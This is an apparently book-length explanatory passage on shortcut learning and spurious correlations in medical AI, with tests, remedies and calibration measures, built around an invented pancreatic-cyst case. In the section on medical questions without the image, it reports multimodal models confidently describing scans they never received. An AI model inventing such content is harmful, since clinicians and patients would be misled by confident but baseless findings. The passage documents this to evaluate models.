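Delphi-2M was trained on data from UK Biobank, which did not have every type of record for every volunteer and period. When someone's hospital data are missing, their record lacks all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. Hospitals make 93% of the septicaemia (blood poisoning) diagnoses in the cohort, so a person without hospital data will hardly ever have that label, however ill they were. Any hospital code in a record means that the person's hospital data exist and could include septicaemia.

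Delphi-2M learned this pattern. Shmatko and colleagues report that the rate of septicaemia it predicts is eight times as high in people with any other hospital record as in people without one. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the average factor is about ten. Part of this must be real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker on average than others. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of these associations may reflect true routes to a diagnosis, but they consider others to be artefacts of incomplete data, and the factor of eight does not separate the two. The distinction matters inside a hospital because every patient there has a hospital record, so a model that raises its predictions for anyone who has one would raise them for the whole ward.

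People who died before recruitment are missing from UK Biobank because volunteers had to be alive to join, so deaths appear in the data only after recruitment. Staff recorded body mass index, smoking and drinking at recruitment. Shmatko and colleagues warn that an analysis over time can wrongly attribute the sudden rise in mortality after recruitment to these lifestyle entries.

The same rule filters out many people who had the deadliest cancers. Someone who developed pancreatic cancer at 50 and died at 51 could not volunteer at 60, but one of the few survivors could. As a result, cancers that began early in the volunteers' lives look more survivable in the data than they were.

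Records of operations include only the patients surgeons chose to operate on, and this selection can create a correlation that doesn't exist among patients as a whole. In a simplified example, with figures separate from those in the surgeon's case, 10,000 people have pancreatic cysts and 3% of them have cancer. One in ten has a widened pancreatic duct, and the risk of cancer is 21% for these people and 1% for everyone else. One in ten of the 10,000 has abdominal pain, which is unrelated to either the duct or cancer. Surgeons operate on anyone who has a widened duct or pain.

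| | Patients | With cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with pain | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Everyone without pain | 9,000 | 270 | 3% |
| Operated on, with pain | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Operated on, without pain | 900 | 189 | 21% |

Pain makes no difference to the risk of cancer in the whole group. But among the patients who had an operation, those without pain have seven times the risk of those with it, because a widened duct was the surgeons' only reason to operate on them. Diagnosis codes do not include the width of the duct, so a model trained on these operations would treat the absence of symptoms as a danger sign. Such a model would give the surgeon's 64-year-old patient a higher score because the patient has no symptoms.

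### What the doctors did

A medical record describes what doctors did as well as how patients were. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much knowing what doctors did helps a model predict survival. They took the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and tried to predict from a single type of laboratory test who would be alive three years later. One set of models used the test's result. Another used its timing, meaning the hour, the weekday and whether the patient had recently had the same test. Both sets also used age, sex and race. For 174 types of test, adding the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of those types (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

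Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am were less likely to survive for three years than patients with an abnormal count from a test at 4 pm. The survival rate was 85.4% for the 4 am group, compared with 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% for those with an abnormally low one. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is sick. Survival differed even more with the time between tests. Only 78.9% of patients survived if they had a normal count less than a day after a previous test, compared with 97.4% of those with a low count after a gap of at least a year.

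Even the fact that a test had been ordered was linked to a patient's risk of death. For 211 of the 272 types of test in the study, patients who had the test were more likely to die than others of the same age, sex and race. For another 22, patients who had the test were less likely to die. These included cholesterol tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

The data are twenty years old and the models were deliberately simple, so the 68% may not carry over to a system with thousands of inputs. Agniel and colleagues also object to calling these effects noise, because they contain real information about patients. But that information depends on hospital routine. If a hospital starts taking everyone's blood at 4 am to have the results ready for the morning round, the hour of the test no longer distinguishes sick patients from the others, although a very high white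 cell count still means much the same as before.

A model can also learn from a missing test result. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on older records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The records had a zero wherever no one had measured blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, and the model assigned those patients a lower risk. Doctors had probably skipped the test in people who looked well. For heart rate, 91% of the patients had a zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

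The pneumonia records come from an American project of the mid-1990s, which also produced the best-known case of a treatment that hid a risk. The project aimed to identify patients whose risk of death was low enough for them to be treated at home. One of the methods it tested produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

That was true of the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average patient. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home and 5% in intensive care, and that 95% of them go to intensive care. The records would then show a death rate of about 6% for asthmatic patients, well below the 11% for all patients in the real data. A hospital that relied on the 6% figure would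 send asthmatic patients home, where 20% of them would die.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can inspect. The team still chose logistic regression. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which could have been removed, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data and trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared to be protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

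Surgery could hide risk in a register of cyst patients in the same way. When a surgeon removes a cyst before it turns malignant, the cancer register never receives a diagnosis, and whatever prompted the operation looks harmless in the data. A model trained on that data would score some of the patients who most need surgery too low, so a surgeon who doubts a 0.92 from it also has reason to doubt a 0.08.

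### Hospitals and their machines

X-ray images carry traces of the place and equipment that produced them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and showed that a neural network could identify with high accuracy which hospital an image came from. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, recognising the hospital can help a model predict pneumonia.

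COVID-19 led to an extreme case of this. X-rays of the disease were scarce in 2020, so several developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from a different one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a training set of this type. It combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, from a collection compiled from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, however trivial, therefore perfectly separated the images labelled as COVID-19 from the rest.

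The resulting models did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their performance on images from Spain. They relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, because the style of the letters differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the letters, and shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients had sat or stood differently in the two collections.

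DeGrave and colleagues had expected training data from a single region to be safer. They repeated the experiment using only Spanish images, all from the area around Valencia, and the models again did well on images from their own collections and badly on images from elsewhere. The images without COVID-19 came from one hospital, while those with it came from a wider range of hospitals and a later period, and these differences were apparently enough to cause the same problem. A national database is not uniform just because it covers one country under one set of rules.

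Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also worked in the new hospitals. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex from images in either dataset, which would help them wherever COVID-19 is more common in one sex. The half of the performance that survived the move was therefore not all due to signs of disease in the lungs, and the researchers estimated that such signs accounted for less than half of the total. A drop in performance is good evidence of a shortcut, but a model that passes external validation may be using one that both hospitals share.

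These models date from the first year of the pandemic, and DeGrave thought it safe to assume that they were rarely or never used clinically, according to a statement by the University of Washington's Allen School, where the team worked. Careless assembly of the data explains part of the failure. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) compared four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. An image's sharpness and contrast predicted its label in the collection that computer scientists had put together, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that the problem extends beyond one disease, and proposes software to check X-ray collections for such differences before anyone trains models on them.

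Coded records have no lettering or contrast, but a model can still tell hospitals apart by their coding habits. One hospital may enter K86.2 for every pancreatic cyst while another uses a vaguer code. If the first hospital is the national centre for pancreatic surgery, its way of coding will correlate with cancer throughout the register.

### A label that stands in for illness

A correlation can also enter through the label. The standard case is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to reach the sickest patients, but the program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Sick people do cost more, but the American health system spends less on Black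 patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care. At a given score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program predicted costs well, as its developers had trained it to do. A test at another hospital that also used costs as the label would have confirmed its accuracy without revealing the problem. To find it, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the scores with a separate measure of how ill the patients were.

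Diagnosis codes reflect illness more closely than bills do, but they are still an imperfect measure of it. Agniel and colleagues mention a study in which paying clinics to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses, presumably without causing more depression. A model trained on records from before and after that change would find depression more common at the clinics that took part. In the case of the cyst, the register records a cancer diagnosis only if someone has examined tissue. Patients who live near a specialist centre may have more scans and biopsies, and so more recorded cancers, than patients with identical cysts elsewhere. A model could then treat any sign of living near the centre as a risk factor for cancer.

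### Why more data need not help

The main attraction of a national database is its size, which weakens the coincidental links between an input and a label that can appear in a small sample. A spurious correlation does not fade with more patients, because it is a regular feature of the records. Adding a million patients from the same registers, with the same referral habits and gaps, only makes the estimate of P(Y | S) in those registers more precise.

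Adding data from another hospital does not always help, even though two hospitals rarely share all their habits. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both models on new images from both hospitals, which should have favoured the model trained on both. They divided the test images into four groups (with and without the disease, at each hospital) and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding the second hospital's data lowered it in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%).

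They propose that this happens because combining images from two hospitals creates a correlation that neither hospital's images had alone. In one of the collections, 26% of the images are labelled as showing oedema, or fluid in the lungs, compared with 1.2% in another. If a developer merged the two, a program that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.69 for oedema, although it would do no better than chance within either hospital. Recognising the hospital is also easy. A network could distinguish two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the middle of the image.

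A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut should become more accurate for sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and for healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and less accurate for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases in which the extra data did harm. Their results are consistent with the earlier finding by Zech and colleagues that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy and the AUC on a mixed test set. Average performance can improve even as the model becomes less accurate for the patients whom the shortcut misclassifies.

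The effect of adding data from a second hospital depended on the disease. The extra data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see on an X-ray, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model relies on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from when the disease itself is difficult to detect. If so, we should expect similar shortcuts when a model predicts early cancer in a pancreatic cyst from diagnosis codes without a scan.

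One common countermeasure is balancing: discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease is equally common in both hospitals' data. In 45 of the 47 cases where the extra data had hurt, balancing gave better results than merging the data unchanged, but the balanced data beat the single hospital's data in only 33 of those 45. Where the extra data had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discards data.

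These models were weak, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. The comparisons might have come out differently with a different threshold for calling an image positive. The study also covers only chest X-rays, so its 43% does not show how often merging two countries' registers would do harm. But the arithmetic behind the result applies to any two sources where a disease is more common in one than the other.

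Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, provided a more absurd example in December 2024. They trained standard image networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the person avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from an American osteoarthritis study, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers ruled out chance, which is not a plausible explanation with that many images. They also said they had not discovered anything about knees or diet.

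The networks could also use other information in the X-rays. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and marks that identify the clinic. Some of the same researchers had already pointed to such a shortcut in predicting patients' outcomes, in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024). Diet varies between regions and groups of people, so a network that can identify the clinic or the type of patient can guess at the diet. ZME Science gives the network's accuracy as 98.2% for identifying the clinic, 98.7% for the patient's sex and 92.1% for race, though these figures may be AUCs, since it also calls the AUCs for beans and beer accuracies.

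The team tried to remove these cues and had little success. When they blocked one, the network relied on another it hadn't used before, and it could even learn to identify the year of the X-ray. Developers who have blocked one known shortcut therefore can't assume that the model now relies on signs of the disease.

If the model had predicted something medically plausible, such as a future hip fracture, with the same AUC of 0.73, the result might have been mistaken for a discovery. The shortcut was obvious with beans and beer only because everyone knows that a person's knees don't show whether they consume them.

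### Strange but stable

An odd predictor is not always spurious. Men drink more beer than women on average, and the networks could recognise a man's knee, so part of the beer result probably rests on a link between sex and beer drinking that would hold in most hospitals, even though it has nothing to do with knees. In the Allen School's statement, DeGrave gave a similar example of a model that might infer from an X-ray that a patient is old, and so more likely to have COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but unexpected and hidden from the doctor. A doctor who already knows the patient's age also learns nothing new from it, but may mistake the score for an independent reading of the lungs.

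Plausible predictors can be spurious, too. A previous hospital stay is an obvious risk factor for septicaemia, yet some of Delphi-2M's eightfold increase in risk probably comes from gaps in the data. How strange an input looks is therefore a poor guide to whether its correlation will hold in a new hospital. It is more useful to ask what sustains the correlation and whether the new hospital shares those conditions. The hour of a blood test predicts death as long as night-time tests are mostly for the very sick, which is true of many hospitals and easy to check, but the style of a letter on an X-ray predicts COVID-19 only in the two collections where they happened to coincide.

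The asthma pattern is harder to classify, because whether it holds depends on how people use it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the same pneumonia models, describes the pattern as "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer can use it to forecast deaths under the usual care, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to admit an asthmatic patient, because that decision changes the care that made the risk low. The pattern could pass external validation at every hospital that sends asthmatic patients to intensive care, and still fail once a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

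The surgical-referral code in the invented case is a reasonable predictor of cancer in the registers, where some doctors had looked at a scan and decided to refer the patient while others had decided not to. Patients need a referral to get an appointment at the surgeon's clinic, so all of them have the code, whether or not they have cancer. Its likelihood ratio there is 100% divided by 100%, or 1, and the AUC of the code alone falls from 0.80 in the registers to 0.50 in the clinic. The model's parameters haven't changed, so the code still raises the 64-year-old's score.

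## Testing a model for spurious correlations

The developers' own results would not reveal the problem with the referral code, because their test patients came from the same registers as their training patients. Someone has to test for it specifically. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's posture.) They found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. The detection methods they found examine the data, the model, or its uncertainty and bias. The remedies change the data, separate or suppress features inside the model, or build in medical knowledge.

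Most of the research is on images, but the same tests work on coded records, where an input is easier to remove. It makes sense for a hospital or developer to start with the tests that require the fewest resources.

### Splitting the results

In the easiest test, developers use their existing results to calculate the AUC, sensitivity and specificity separately for each hospital, period, data source and patient group, and for patients with and without the suspect input. A large gap between groups is a reason to suspect a spurious correlation, as is an AUC that is high overall but low within every group. The AUC of a model that used only the referral code would drop from 0.80 across the registers to 0.50 among referred patients and 0.50 among those without a referral, because all patients in each group would get the same score.

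A gap in performance between groups can have causes other than a spurious correlation. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions. Its performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade of the patient's age, but they found no clear sign that it was using age as a shortcut. A condition may look different in older people, or doctors may label it less reliably.

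Sensitivity estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If a clinic has records of 30 cancers and the model flags 27 of them, the model's true sensitivity there could be between about 74% and 97%. Splitting the results by hospital will not expose a shortcut that works equally well at every hospital. The referral code would be such a shortcut if every region had the same referral habits.

### Removing or replacing an input

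If the developers suspect an input, they can delete it from the test records, or shuffle it so that each patient gets another patient's value, and run the model again. A large change in the scores or the AUC means the model relies on that input. Deleting a genuine warning sign would also change the scores, so whether the model should rely on the input is a medical question.

Deleting a code from a patient's record removes the evidence the code gave, but it also adds the evidence given by its absence. In the registers, 80% of patients with cancer have the referral code, against 20% of those without cancer, so its presence multiplies the odds of cancer by 4 and its absence divides them by 4. Suppose the model uses the code in exactly this way, independently of the rest of the record. A score of 0.92 corresponds to odds of 11.5. Deleting the code divides these odds by 16, which lowers the score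 to 0.42, but part of that drop comes from counting the lack of a referral as evidence against cancer. Ignoring the code altogether would mean dividing the odds by only 4, which gives a score of 0.74.

The test can also miss a shortcut. If the record also contains a code for a visit to the surgical clinic, the model may get the same information from that code, and deleting the referral will barely change the score.

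Developers who don't know which spurious correlation to look for can test a model with the part of the input that should matter removed. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this with chest X-rays in *Mask of truth*. For one label, pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs), a network trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.86 when they blacked out the lungs and 0.47 when they blacked out everything else.

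The tight outline around the lungs may explain that result, because it could cut off the fluid, which lies between the lung and the chest wall. When the team kept a rectangle around the lungs instead, the AUC rose to 0.91. Another of their results is stronger evidence of a spurious correlation. Networks trained on images with that whole rectangle blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion when tested on similar images.

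### Medical questions without the image

Developers often test multimodal models, which take both images and text, with exam-style questions about a scan. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025 such questions without supplying the images. Across six sets of questions, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images, with the medical sets at the upper end of that range. The models often described the missing image confidently and in detail, which would be dangerous if a hospital's upload failed unnoticed.

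The 70–80% figure is somewhat inflated, because guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice test. But the team also trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same set, this model beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the wording of the questions.

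Removing the image from a question is a better test of the question than of the model. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and found that models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response, but it does not show how much GPT-4o relies on an image when it has one. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined six sets of questions, likewise cautions that clues in the text do not mean that models never use the images.

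Swapping the image for another patient's is more informative. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A system that has answered correctly should change its answer if the new X-ray shows the opposite finding, and keep it if the finding is the same. Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the finding was reversed and 18–26% when it was not, so they were using the image, though far from reliably. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 15% either way, so its answers did not follow the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

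Ordinary accuracy scores hid much of the models' reliance on spurious correlations. A language model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on a subset where the finding was always present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%. When Lotfinia and colleagues used 200 cases split evenly between yes and no, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

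### Cases where the suspect and the disease disagree

The developers can also test the model only on the patients in the registers for whom the referral code is misleading, namely those with cancer but no code and those with the code but no cancer. A model that used only the code would score every patient without cancer above every patient with it, giving an AUC of 0, while a model that ignored the code should do about as well as usual. Most models will fall in between, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the code is outweighing the signs of disease.

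In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) took breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients at one American hospital and trained two kinds of network to tell image slices with a tumour from slices without one. In each experiment, they deliberately tied the label completely to one other feature. For example, all the slices with a tumour came from scanners with one magnetic field strength, and all those without came from scanners with another. The validation images had the same link, but the test images, from 150 other patients, did not.

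| Feature tied to the tumour label | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70–75% | 74–77% |
| Menopausal status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |

When field strength was the shortcut, accuracy fell from near-perfect in validation to little better than chance. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and got similar results. People cannot tell apart images from the two kinds of scanner, so a radiologist looking through the training images would not have noticed the problem. The table also shows that a perfect correlation does not always become a shortcut. The networks made little use of the planned surgery, presumably because a single slice does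 not show which operation a patient will have.

This test needs enough patients who have the suspected feature without the disease, and enough who have the disease without the feature. The surgeon's clinic has cancer-free patients with the referral code but no cancer patients without it, so it cannot run the full comparison on its own records.

### A second model trained on the suspect alone

The developers can also train a small second model on only the suspect input. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the data contain a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML*, which describes a set of tools for detecting shortcuts, cites earlier work in which the model of scanner strongly predicted whether an image had a hip fracture label.

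This test needs only the data, so developers can run it before they train the main model. It shows which shortcuts are available, but not whether the main model uses them. In the breast MRI experiment, the planned surgery would have predicted the label perfectly, but the networks did not depend on it.

### Probing the model's internal layers

Developers with access to a model's internal layers can check whether the model encodes a variable they suspect is spuriously correlated with the outcome. They freeze the trained model, take the numbers that a late layer produces for each patient, and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict the variable from those numbers. If the probe predicts the variable well, the layer encodes it.

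Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays, then used a probe on them. The networks had never received the patients' ages, but the probe could estimate age with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age would have given an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion networks therefore encoded some information about age.

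A model can encode a feature without relying on it much. The researchers compared two sets of networks that a probe alone could not have told apart, because both encoded age about equally strongly, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on data where patients with and without effusion had similar ages, and by 47% in those trained on data where the patients with effusion were older.

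### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues test whether a model uses the information it encodes with a four-step method called shortcut testing. They vary the encoding and check whether the model's unfairness changes with it.

1. They add a second output to the network, so that it predicts both effusion and age from the same internal features. This is called multitask training.
2. They multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared features encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age out of them. They used 25 factors and trained five models with each, 125 in all.
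3. For each model they measure how strongly it encodes age, using a probe, and how unfair it is. Unfairness here means that the rates of true and false positives change with age. Their measure, s, corresponds to a change by a factor of about exp(10s) per decade, so an s of 0.01 is a change of 10.5%.
4. They discard models with an AUC below 0.8 and calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness across the rest.

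On the original X-rays the correlation was −0.22. A larger error means weaker encoding, so the negative correlation means that models that encoded age less tended to be slightly fairer. The team then removed some of the older patients without effusion and the younger patients with it, until the average ages of patients with and without effusion differed by 11 years instead of 3. The correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, there was no significant correlation. The test therefore responded as it should to a shortcut of known strength. It also showed that a model for detecting an enlarged heart was using race as a shortcut.

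In the acne model the correlation was −0.18, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), even though patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main reason for the model's uneven performance. But the acne result is only weak evidence that there was no shortcut, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the X-rays (p = 0.02), and the two p-values fall on either side of the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

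Shortcut testing can detect a shortcut but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. Running the test involves training about a hundred models and requires a record of the suspect attribute for every patient, so probably only the developers can do it.

### Finding a suspect that nobody has named

Almost all these tests require someone to first suspect a particular feature of the data. A referral code is a fairly easy one to think of, but the hour of a blood test or a gap in a hospital's records is less obvious, and a national database contains thousands of candidates.

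Some methods search for possible spurious correlations. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends one called Reveal2Revise, which looks for unusual behaviour inside a model, locates its source, corrects the model and tests it again. The software calculates how much each internal feature contributed to each prediction and groups similar cases. A person then examines the groups that stand out. In a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, these groups included images with rulers, hair or the black rim of a microscope's field of view.

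Once an expert has confirmed that rulers are a problem, the software finds the direction in a layer's numbers that best separates images with a ruler from those without. It ranks all the images along that direction, and the expert checks the highest-ranked ones, corrects any wrong labels and repeats the process. Pahde and colleagues used this method to find images whose rulers nobody had labelled.

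The search for unusual internal features is least effective at finding the most important shortcuts, those that dominate a model's predictions, because they affect the model's behavior all the time and so don't stand out. The team added timestamps to images of the gut and static to heart recordings, and neither showed up clearly in this search, although other methods in the study detected both. An unusual feature may also be a real but rare sign of disease, so a medical expert still has to judge each one. The experiments covered images and heart recordings, and the method may work differently on diagnosis codes.

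### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for a suspect code is to delete it from all the records and retrain the model. The AUC on the register data will probably fall, since the code predicted cancer there, but that loss would not matter in the surgeon's clinic. The greater risk is that the model switches to another code that carries the same information, as the knee X-ray networks did when researchers blocked one cue.

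Developers can also suppress a feature inside a trained model, which avoids retraining but may remove useful information. Pahde and colleagues compared suppressing the feature in every image with suppressing it only in images that seemed to contain it. On gut images without the added timestamp, the first method was 83% accurate and the selective method 97%. In the melanoma model, the selective method's accuracy still fell from 87% on clean images to 60% when the researchers added the microscope rim to images of every class.

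Rebalancing changes the training data so that the suspected attribute and the label are no longer correlated. Other methods penalise the model during training for relying on that attribute. Müller and Berens (2026) compared the two approaches in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, using chest X-rays in which 95% of the training images showed either a man with pleural effusion or a woman without it. They rebalanced the data by repeating images of the rarer combinations. Most of the penalty methods divided the network's internal features into one part for effusion and one for sex, and penalised any statistical dependence between the two. An "adversarial" version instead penalised features from which a second model could predict sex. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on a set in which the link between sex and effusion was reversed.

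| Training method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, reversed test | Sex predicted from effusion features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial penalty | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
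| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Rebalancing alone did nearly as well as the best methods and was the quickest. Sex could still be predicted from the effusion features more often than the 50% expected by chance, but the network evidently made little use of this information. Adding the distance correlation penalty to rebalancing helped more on eye scans with an artificial shortcut, raising the AUC in the reversed test from 0.90 to 0.98. But another penalty that Müller and Berens tried on the chest X-rays lowered the AUC on ordinary images from 0.79 to 0.74.

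A 95% link is extreme, and the remedies generally helped less when the link was weaker. The study also dealt with only one known shortcut at a time.

In the shortcut-testing experiments, balancing the patients' ages did not lower the average AUC, which was 0.883 compared with 0.882 on the original data. The models trained on deliberately biased data had a higher AUC, 0.901, because age helped them on test patients with the same bias. If a remedy lowers the AUC on the developers' own data, the drop may therefore be only the amount the shortcut had added.

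The hospital could also ask the developers to retrain the model on its own patients. This would stop the model from relying on the referral code, since every patient in the surgeon's clinic has it. But the clinic sees only about 30 cancers per 1,000 patients and would have to follow patients for three years to know their outcomes. That is very little data for a large model, and the retrained model could learn new shortcuts from the clinic's habits.

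### What a hospital can test from outside

A hospital that buys a model can rarely inspect its layers or training data, so it has to leave probes, shortcut testing and Reveal2Revise to the developers. If it has enough patients with known outcomes, it can still split the results by patient group, test the model on cases that have the suspected feature or the disease but not both, and train a small model on that feature alone. If the contract allows it to run the model on altered records, it can also delete or swap inputs. Lotfinia and colleagues needed access only to the systems' inputs and outputs for their swaps.

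Altering the record is the most practical of these tests in the 64-year-old's case. The surgeon's team can copy the clinic's records, delete the referral code from every copy and compare the new scores with the old ones, without waiting to learn who has cancer. They should compare the scores rather than the AUC, because the code may raise every score in the clinic without changing their order, which would leave the AUC unchanged.

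## Reading a confidence score

Even if the model does not depend on the referral code, the surgeon still has to find out what 0.92 means, because a score like this could represent any of four things.

A confidence score of 92% beside a cancer prediction may be the model's raw output, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody has compared with patient outcomes. It may be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 92 of every 100 patients with this score had cancer. It may describe how certain an estimate is. For example, the estimated risk could be 5%, with a 92% chance that the true figure lies between 3% and 8%. Or it may be the model's overall accuracy, in which case the screen would show the same 92% for every patient.

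The developers in the invented case say the score is a calibrated probability. They checked the calibration on the same surgical records as before, in which 30% of patients had cancer.

### Calibration in ten groups

To check calibration, developers sort patients by score, divide them into groups and compare each group's average score with the share of its patients who had the disease. The invented results below are for 1,000 patients in the surgical records, in ten groups of 100. They are consistent with the 90% sensitivity and specificity that the developers reported.

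| Group | Average score | Patients with cancer, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 92 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 97 |

The two columns agree closely, so the model is well calibrated for these patients. The ten points would lie almost on the diagonal of a graph with the score along the bottom and the observed share up the side. The check is less precise when the groups are small. With 92 cancers among 100 patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

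A calibrated score can also be uninformative. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated, since 30% of them have cancer. Delphi-2M comes close to this for some diseases. Shmatko and colleagues found that its predicted asthma rates differ little between people of the same age and sex, so even a well-calibrated rate adds little to what a doctor already knows.

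### Measures of calibration

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average score with the overall share of patients who have the disease:

calibration-in-the-large = average score − share of patients with the disease

In the table both are 0.30, so the difference is zero. But a model could pass this test with scores that are too high for some patients and too low for others. Statisticians therefore also fit a line to the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

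ln(odds of disease) = a + b × ln(odds according to the score)

Here b is the calibration slope. A calibrated model has b = 1 and a = 0. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. If b were 0.5 and a were 0, only 77% of patients with a score of 0.92 would have cancer, while 23% of those with a score of 0.08 would have it. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close together.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's score, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others:

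Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²
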